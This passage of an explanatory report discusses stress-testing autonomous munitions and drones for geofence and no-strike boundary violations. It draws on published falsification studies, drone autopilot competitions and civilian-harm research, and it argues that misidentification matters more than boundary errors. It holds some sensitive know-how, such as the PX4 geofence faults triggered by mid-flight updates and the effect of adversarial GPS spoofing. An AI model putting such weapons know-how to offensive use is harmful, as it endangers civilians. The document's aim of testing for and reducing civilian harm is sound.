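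Lee's framework can also compare two systems by looking for failures that occur in one but not the other. After a software update, a tester could use this to find flights in which the old version stays inside the area and the new one leaves it.

The method tends to find failures that the system could not have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019). For the munition, the search might return a hundred flights in which a parked truck drives out of the area after the last moment of recall. Corso and colleagues added knowledge about driving to their search for failures in a self-driving car, which then found a larger and more varied set. A weapons tester could similarly reduce the reward for any violation that begins after the last moment of recall.

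Some disturbances to a weapon have no natural likelihood. An enemy who spoofs a munition's satellite signal chooses the bias in its position, and will choose one that does the most harm. If testers model that bias as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m, a bias of 1,000 m is practically impossible, so adaptive stress testing would never generate it. Testers should use likelihoods for weather and ordinary sensor error, and plain falsification for anything an enemy controls.

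### The UxAS experiment

No public study appears to have searched an armed system for boundary violations in this way. Armed forces and manufacturers may have done so in secret, but the published experiments use unarmed aircraft or the software that plans their flights. They test where an aircraft goes, and none simulates a weapon's release or impact.

Tuncali, Hoxha and colleagues' *Experience Report* (2018), a short conference paper, describes the experiment closest to a military mission. The team connected S-TaLiRo to UxAS, a program from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that plans missions for uncrewed aircraft. UxAS turns a task, such as searching along a line or over an area, into a list of waypoints. A second program, AMASE, simulates the aircraft and the autopilot that follows the waypoints.

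Tuncali and colleagues added monitors to UxAS that scored how well the aircraft carried out its search tasks. They then used "and" to combine these scores with the tolerant keep-out rule, with its 10-second limit. S-TaLiRo could vary the aircraft's start and end points, its headings, speed and altitude, the wind and the GPS signal. Its optimisers include simulated annealing, which usually moves towards lower scores but sometimes accepts a higher one to escape a local minimum.

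The search falsified the specification. The presentation shows the result as a video but doesn't give the ranges for the disturbances, the number of simulations or a comparison with random testing. It therefore demonstrates that a falsification tool can work with real military planning software, but not how hard the violation was to find or how often it would happen. Because the specification joined the rules, a negative score could have come from a badly performed search task instead of a zone violation.

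### Drones and obstacles

Better numbers are available for civil drones because several of the most widely used autopilots are open-source. PGFuzz, a tool from 2021, tested three of them, ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi, against 56 rules written in temporal logic. It measured how close the drone was to breaking a rule and chose inputs that reduced the distance. It also analysed the autopilot's code to find which commands, settings and environmental conditions could affect each rule, so it didn't waste runs on the others. In 48 hours it found 156 previously unknown bugs, and the developers confirmed 106 of them. These totals cover all the rules, so they don't show how often a geofence failed.

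Since 2024, researchers have competed to find dangerous flights in PX4-Avoidance, an add-on to PX4 that steers around obstacles using a camera. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, set out the rules. Each entry is a program that places boxes in an area of 70 by 40 m along a given route, without overlaps, to make the drone fly too close to one. In 2025 and 2026, a program could use 100 simulations per route. The organisers then simulated each selected test three times and gave points for the closest approach:

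| Closest approach to an obstacle | Points |
|---|---|
| Under 0.25 m | 5 |
| 0.25 to 1 m | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 1 |
| Over 1.5 m | 0 |

A drone's closest approach to a box is the same quantity as its lowest signed distance from a keep-out area, so the competition's searches resemble those for a flight rule. But the drone can see a box, while the edge of a no-fly zone exists only in its stored map. The competition therefore tests vision and steering together, and its results don't measure how well PX4 obeys a geofence.

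Computing time is a serious constraint, because simulating one of these flights can take several minutes. At three minutes each, the 4,900 random dives in the wind-and-bias example would take about ten days. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes a competition entry that first tested random obstacles in a crude simulator, about ten times as fast, and ran only the promising ones in the full simulator. When Shrinah and colleagues rescored the 2025 entries alongside their own method, this one came second of seven. Another 2025 entry, listed by ICST (2025), the software testing conference that hosted the competition, used reinforcement learning to place the obstacles.

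Shrinah and colleagues replaced the crude simulator with a neural network. They simulated 2,716 random arrangements of two boxes around one straight route, and trained the network to predict the closest approach. To reuse it on other routes, they rotated and shifted one leg of each route until it lined up with the training route. The network then screened large numbers of arrangements, and only the best went to the full simulator. These were the results on three competition routes:

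| Times the route crosses the obstacle area | Typical prediction error | Simulations with a dangerous flight |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.71 m | 49% |
| Two | 1.35 m | 34% |
| Three | 1.46 m | 42% |

Overall, 375 of 900 simulations (42 percent) produced a dangerous flight, compared with about 10 percent for the random arrangements. The network was useful even where its typical error was nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold, because it only had to pick out promising arrangements.

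The fourfold improvement is probably not exact, because the 10 percent comes from the training route and the 42 percent from the competition routes, which may be easier or harder. The 900 simulations also exclude the 2,716 used to train the network. With those included, 640 of 3,616 simulations, or 18 percent, produced a dangerous flight. The advantage grows each time someone reuses the network, so a tester with fifty missions to check gains more than a tester with one.

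In replays, 53 of the 60 flights that the method had classed as dangerous under the 2024 rules were still dangerous when averaged over three new simulations, as were 58 of the 60 under the 2025 rules. The rest may have been close to the threshold, where small variations between runs can change the classification.

Success in finding dangerous flights on one route did not guarantee success on another. Under the 2024 rules, an entry called CAMBA produced dangerous flights in 7 of the 20 tests that counted on one route and in none of 20 on another. An entry called TUMB produced 2 on the first route and 16 on the second. The drone would have looked safe to a tester who used only CAMBA on the second route.

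A search can also find many violations but few distinct faults. Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied arrangements of boxes of any 2026 entry on all three routes, but its flight paths ranked only third for variety on one route and fourth on the other two. Very different obstacles were making the drone do much the same thing. In the invented mission, a search could similarly return 50 combinations of wind and bias that all push the warhead over the same stretch of the eastern edge, and fixing one fault might remove all 50.

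### Drones and geofences

Tests of actual geofences have found a different kind of failure, which depends on the order of events. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) reports several in the PX4 autopilot. PX4 checks a mission against the geofence at upload but does not check it again if the geofence changes, so a drone can follow a route that was legal at take-off into a new no-fly zone. PX4 also does not consistently check whether an updated home position is inside a no-fly zone, so a drone that returns home automatically may enter one.

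The search has to be able to change the zones or the home position in mid-flight, and to choose when, because varying the wind would not reveal either fault. For example, if the commander closes the airspace over the helicopter pad at 600 s, a munition with the same fault whose stored route crosses the pad at 700 s would still fly over it.

Another fault occurs when two no-fly zones are close together. PX4 tries to push a drone out of a zone it has entered, and the drone can oscillate between the two zones. A strict rule would catch this at the first entry, but the tolerant rule might not, because it permits repeated short entries.

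In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when both a geofence and a human pilot can control a drone. They tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that works with PX4. In the geofence tests, the drone crossed a fence set to trigger a warning, a return or a landing, and a simulated pilot then switched flight modes after a short, medium or long delay. Their program sampled these combinations without using a margin, and a decision tree classed each run as a pass, a failure or an invalid test.

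Three problems caused 11 failures in 1,080 geofence tests. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and flying to an old target position. In the other two, it ignored the pilot's attempt to take over, either after the fence had triggered a return home or after the fence had given a warning.

Chambers and colleagues then tested the six failures on a real drone, and four recurred. All three failures from tests without a geofence occurred again in real flight. Of the three that involved a geofence, only the rapid switching recurred, and the pilot had to intervene to prevent a crash. In the other two cases, the real drone obeyed the pilot as intended. The researchers suspect that the simulator represents geofences poorly. They also found that the real drone responded to its fences inconsistently, often registering a breach earlier than expected.

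Six failures are too few to give a reliable rate. The experimenters also flew only tests that had failed in simulation, so they could measure false alarms but not how often a drone passes in simulation and then breaches the geofence in flight, which is the more dangerous error. MazraehKhatiri (2026), in a thesis on testing autonomous robots, describes this gap between simulation and reality as a main obstacle to finding critical failures before deployment. To measure the gap for a munition, testers would have to fly a sample of the missions that passed as well as those that failed, with an inert warhead and a geofence well inside the test range's boundary.

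## Are boundary violations the easiest engagement failures to find?

Boundary violations are among the easiest engagement failures to write down as a rule, because a tester can check whether a warhead landed outside its area by comparing the point of impact with the boundary on a map. The effort a search program needs to reach one varies enormously. Boundary violations may also matter less in use than other failures, because the record of past strikes suggests that those harm more civilians.

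### Writing the rule

Checking for a boundary violation takes arithmetic rather than judgement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The strict boundary rules are all safety properties, so a single recorded flight can prove that a system broke one. Proving that a system broke a liveness property takes a formal argument that the good thing will never happen.

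Boundary rules suit a search program too, because the margin usually changes smoothly with the disturbances and shows the program which way to go.

Other engagement failures compare like this:

| Failure | What decides the verdict | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation | Position and map | Metres from the edge |
| Collision | Positions of two vehicles | Metres between them |
| Wrong target | What the target really is | None, but a recognition score can stand in |
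| Disproportionate harm | Expected harm against expected military advantage | None, but predicted casualties can partly stand in |

Collisions are at least as easy to define as boundary violations. Corso and colleagues name the closest approach as a common score for collisions. Under the near-miss rule they give, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same moment. Checking that rule doesn't require a map, so map errors can't affect the result.

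A wrong-target rule can be just as short. In a simulation, the tester has placed every vehicle and knows which one is a school bus, so "release implies the target is a military vehicle" gives a clear verdict. But the rule provides no margin to guide a search, because a vehicle either is a bus or isn't. The tester can use the munition's recognition score instead, as with rare releases. However, recognition software can react erratically to small changes in an image, so the score may stay at 0.3 for hundreds of runs and then jump to 0.95 when a shadow moves. When the targets are people, even the correct verdict may be disputed, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.

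Disproportionate harm is the hardest of the four to write as a testable condition. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage that the commander anticipates, and military advantage has no unit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put this question last among five basic questions to answer before engaging any target. A tester can check a related rule instead, because rules of engagement can require higher-level approval for a strike when predicted civilian casualties exceed a cut-off. If the cut-off is 5 and the prediction is 3, the margin is 2 people. The margin shows whether the right officer approved the strike, but a strike below the cut-off can still be excessive. The prediction is also doubtful, because a 2018 study quoted in Defense Daily found that nobody had ever calibrated the estimation process against real outcomes.

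### How fast a search gets there

No public competition has tested this on weapons. The nearest evidence is from ARCH-COMP, the yearly contest between falsification tools, whose models include cars, a steam condenser and a fighter aircraft. Many of its rules, like a geofence rule, require some quantity to stay within a limit at all times. In 2026, each tool had ten attempts at each rule and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Khandait and colleagues also report the results of a purely random search, which are a good measure of how rare the violations are.

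The tools were tested with free inputs, which each team could vary over time as it chose, and with stepped inputs, which stayed constant between jumps. For the car with an automatic gearbox, stepped inputs could jump at most once every 5 seconds. The table shows how many of the ten random attempts succeeded and the average number of simulations the successful attempts used. The shares are 95 percent confidence bounds from Part-X, a program that divides the possible inputs into regions and estimates what share of them break the rule.

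| Rule | Random search, free | Share, free | Random search, stepped | Share, stepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: the car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0–0.07% | 0 | 0–0.06% |
| AT2: its engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (7.6 runs) | 9–18% | 10 (18.8 runs) | 12–28% |
| AT51: after shifting into first gear, it stays there for 2.5 s | 1 (923 runs) | 0% | 10 (20.5 runs) | 22–59% |
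| SC: steam pressure stays between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 s | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0–0.003% |

AT1 and AT2 are nearly the same formula, each setting one limit on one quantity. Yet random search found a violation of the engine limit in about 8 runs and never found one of the speed limit in 15,000 runs with each form of input. A short "always" formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will find a violation quickly.

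The share of violating inputs explains most of the difference. If 9 to 18 percent of inputs break a rule, a random search should need 6 to 11 runs on average, and 7.6 is in that range. For the speed limit, 15,000 stepped runs without a violation suggest a share below 0.02 percent, a tighter bound than Part-X's.

The speed limit's share is probably so small because breaking it takes sustained acceleration. A burst of throttle can raise engine speed quickly, but a car reaches a high speed only if it accelerates hard for most of the 20 seconds and hardly brakes. With 5-second steps, that means four throttle settings and four brake settings. If all eight had to fall in the most favourable third of their range (an invented fraction), the chance would be (1/3)⁸, or 1 in 6,561. A munition's boundary violations can also have brief or sustained causes. One gust just before impact might be enough to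 push a warhead over an edge 10 m away, while crossing an edge 1 km away might take a navigation error that builds in the same direction for half the flight.

Guidance from the score helped some tools violate the speed limit but not others. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found a violation in every attempt, after 31 runs on average. ATheNA never found one, even though its developers had written a hint that favoured full throttle and light braking. GLLMPro, which gets suggestions from the language model GPT-5, found one on the first run every time. Its prompts included the signal names, and anyone who reads "throttle" and "brake" can guess how to make a car go fast. This supports the idea that boundary violations are easy to find, because it is just as easy to guess that a strong wind towards the border might cause one.

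How easily a search found violations of the gear rule, AT51, depended on the form of the inputs. Random search succeeded once in ten attempts with free inputs and every time with stepped ones. Another method, ConBO-LS, went from no successes to ten. It joined its input points with smooth curves in the free form and with sudden jumps in the stepped form, which may explain the difference, since a sudden jump in throttle is more likely to make a gearbox reverse a recent gear change. A weapons tester who models wind as a smooth curve could similarly miss a violation that needs a sharp gust.

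No tool found a violation of the pressure rule. The rule resembles a narrow corridor with an edge on either side, but the only input, steam flow, may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, so the search has very little room to disturb the pressure. We can't tell from these results whether the controller is good enough to hold the pressure however the flow varies, or whether violations exist but are too rare to find in 1,500 runs.

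The rule closest to a geofence is that an F-16 must stay above the ground, since the ground is a keep-out zone. Four of the methods found a crash in all ten attempts, although the organisers' checking software doesn't yet cover this model. Part-X found no crashes and estimated the share of violating inputs at zero, so a tester who used only Part-X would have passed the aircraft despite the crashes other methods found.

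Part-X's estimates of the share of inputs that break a rule are therefore rough. For the second-gear version of AT51 with stepped inputs, it estimated a share of zero, even though it found a violation in all ten attempts. Random search took 74 runs on average to find one, which suggests a share of just over 1 percent. The systems tested are all cars, a plant and an aircraft, so we can't use their run counts to predict how many runs a munition would need. But they show that the number can differ by a factor of a thousand or more between rules that look alike.

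### What a buffer does to the search

The wind-and-bias example shows how quickly the cost can change for a single rule. There, a navigation bias of up to 60 m and a wind of up to 15 m/s could together push the impact at most 120 m east. Everything depends on how far inside the edge the munition aims:

| Aim point's distance inside the edge | Random runs that land outside | Runs to the first violation, on average |
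|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 99.7% | 1 |
| 100 m | 5.6% | 18 |
| 110 m | 1.4% | 72 |
| 115 m | 0.35% | 288 |
| 119 m | 0.014% | 7,200 |
| 120 m or more | none | no violation exists |

On the chart of bias against wind, the extra 15 m cuts each side of the triangle of violations to a quarter of its length, and so its area to a sixteenth. This raises the average from 18 runs at 100 m to 288 at 115 m. The effect grows with the number of disturbances. With five that add up in the same way, the region of violations would shrink by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. A modest buffer can therefore make violations too rare for random testing to find.

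The buffer lengthens the search more than it improves safety. If bias and wind follow the bell curves from the earlier example, the chance that a real dive lands outside falls from about 2 in 10,000 to about 1 in 42,000, roughly a ninefold improvement, while search time increases sixteenfold. A tester who used search time to measure safety would overestimate how much the buffer helps.

In a similar case from the competition, a neural network moves a levitating magnet to a target position and has to settle it within a tolerance, most of which is a percentage of the target value. With free inputs and that percentage set to 3, random search broke the rule in all ten attempts, after 39 runs on average, but at 4 percent it never did. ForeSee, which uses the score to guide its search, still found a violation in nine of ten attempts at 4 percent, but its average rose from 73 runs to 326.

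A tester can also use a buffer to speed up the search. If the truck is 115 m inside the real edge, a temporary edge 15 m further in produces a "violation" in about one of every 18 random runs. The search for a real violation can then start from those flights, which are already close. The results should list these near misses separately, or readers will think the munition left its area far more often than it did.

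### When boundary violations are hard to find

A geofence that works can hide the way to its own failure. Suppose the munition turns back whenever it estimates that it is 50 m from the border:

| Wind from the west | Navigation error | Closest true approach to the border |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 50 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 m | 50 m |
| 15 m/s | 0 m | 50 m |
| 15 m/s | 30 m | 20 m |

The margin does not change with the wind, so a search that varies only the wind cannot use it as a guide. Navigation error does change the margin, because the fence relies on the estimated position. But if the fence fails only when two messages arrive in a particular order, the margin stays at 50 m until the search happens to try that order, then drops sharply. Most of the geofence faults that researchers have found in drones were of this kind.

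One remedy is to split the search in two. The tester first switches the fence off and looks for conditions, such as strong wind, in which the munition would cross the border. The tester then repeats those conditions with the fence on and varies the messages, mode changes and map updates that might disable it. Each search is easier than finding a strong wind and a software fault together in one random flight.

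Violations of strike rules are also harder to find because a flight without an attack can't break them. If the munition attacks in 60 flights out of 1,000, and 1 attack in 18 lands outside the permitted area, only 1 flight in 300 breaks the rule. Moving the aim point 15 m further inside the area reduces this to 1 in 4,800.

The number of protected sites also affects how long testing takes. Besides hospitals and schools, the Joint Chiefs list libraries, sewage works and the pylons that carry civilian power as protected, so a list for one region could easily run to thousands of entries. At four runs per site and three minutes per run, testing 3,000 sites would take 25 days on one computer, or six hours on a hundred.

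Masking is a worse problem than computing time, which testers can buy. For example, a flight might pass 40 m from a school and 200 m from a pumping station, with the wrong outline in the munition's file only for the pumping station. With one combined score, the search may use all its runs on the school, which the munition protects properly, and miss the error at the pumping station.

Some faults are not represented in the simulator, such as a hospital missing from every map the tester has. No search can find them, however simple the formula is.

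### When they are too easy

A tester can make almost any boundary violation easy to find by widening the input ranges. In the wind-and-bias example, with the truck 100 m inside the edge, raising the maximum bias from 60 m to 200 m makes 65 percent of random runs land outside. If receiver tests have never shown a bias above 60 m and nobody is spoofing the signal, most of those runs rely on a bias that the real munition doesn't have.

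Corso and colleagues describe ways to discourage this. The tester can add a term to the search's score that favours likely disturbances, and choose how much weight to give it. The tester can also penalise disturbances that break set constraints, as one project did to make the simulated drivers around a self-driving car follow traffic laws. A weapons tester could do the same to keep trucks on roads and stop them from driving through houses. Too heavy a penalty can rule out realistic behaviour, because drivers do sometimes leave the road when they see a munition diving at them.

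Violations are also too easy to find when the target is closer to the edge than the munition's typical error. With the truck 5 m inside the edge, nearly every run in the table fails. Even with bias and wind drawn from the bell curves, 43 percent of dives would land outside. The commander needs to know this, because the order requires more accuracy than the munition has. But comparing 5 m with the munition's typical error of 28 m would have shown it without any simulation, and a long list of such failures can hide the few that point to a software fault.

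### Which failures matter

The Joint Chiefs' 2015 instruction states in a footnote, without giving figures, that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. The footnote belongs to the first of the method's five questions, whether someone has positively identified the target, and the rest of the method depends on the answer.

Other evidence supports this. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, attributed about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. CNA's "about half" doesn't necessarily conflict with the Joint Chiefs' "most", since CNA counted casualties and the Joint Chiefs counted incidents.

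Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that a precision-guided munition doesn't protect civilians mistaken for a military target. A geofence doesn't protect them either if they are inside the permitted area.

In the drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video, according to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022). To reproduce these two failures in a simulation, the search would have to change who is in the car and put people outside the camera's view, because varying the wind would produce neither.

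*Mistakes in War* (2024) sorts targeting errors in the American counterterrorism campaign into misidentification, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, civilians who entered the area after weapon release, and errors in judging proportionality. None of these is a weapon leaving its permitted area, although a good simulation of weapon effects could catch some cases in which civilians walk into range.

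The categories overlap. A no-strike rule scored on the true map can catch a mistake about a building, as it would have in Kunduz. It can also catch some mistakes about location. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a pilot in the Iraq war who matched information about a threat to the wrong location and attacked friendly troops and civilians. A keep-out area around the troops would have exposed that error. But mistakes about a person or a vehicle in open country will usually break no boundary rule.

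These shares may not apply directly to autonomous weapons, because they come from wars in which people chose the targets, and a machine may make different mistakes. Jamming and spoofing are now common enough that weapons may stray over borders more often than they did in Afghanistan. The record also leaves out incidents that hurt nobody, such as a munition that crosses a border and comes back.

The strongest argument for testing boundaries thoroughly is that a good boundary makes misidentification less dangerous. If a commander confines the munition to a stretch of desert with no civilian traffic, there are no school buses for it to mistake for army trucks. The boundary is then the main protection, and violating it could be the weapon's most serious failure. In a town, civilians are inside the permitted area, so the munition can cause its worst harm without approaching the boundary.

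It is risky for a team to test mainly the rules that are easy to state. Suppose a team writes 40 boundary rules and one rule about target identity, and the munition passes all but the last. "40 of 41 rules passed" sounds reassuring, but the one failure might account for more expected deaths than the other 40 rules could prevent. If misidentification causes 50 percent of civilian casualties and boundary violations cause 5 percent (the second figure is invented), then reducing misidentification by a fifth prevents twice as many casualties as eliminating every boundary violation.

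The American directive may encourage this, because its call for concrete, testable requirements doesn't cover a weapon's AI, including the software that distinguishes a bus from a truck.

Military habits add to the problem. Morais Figueiredo and Lewis (2025), in *Leveraging Data to Reduce Civilian Harm during Military Operations in Populated Areas*, argue that civilians can become a blind spot because armed forces study an operation's likely effects on the enemy and their own troops. Testers who build a simulated town from military data may inherit this blind spot, modeling the barracks accurately but leaving out the civilians. They then can't test whether a munition would misidentify a civilian.

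A team can reduce the bias by listing the failures that could kill people before it considers which ones are easy to express as formulas. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* is a starting point, since it found at least one of 12 pathways to harm in each of more than 2,000 real incidents. The team can then allocate its simulations by expected harm and publish the failures it did not test alongside those it did. It can reuse much of its equipment, because a simulator that can push a munition over the eastern edge of the authorised area can also place a school bus in the middle, in poor light, and record whether the munition dives at it.
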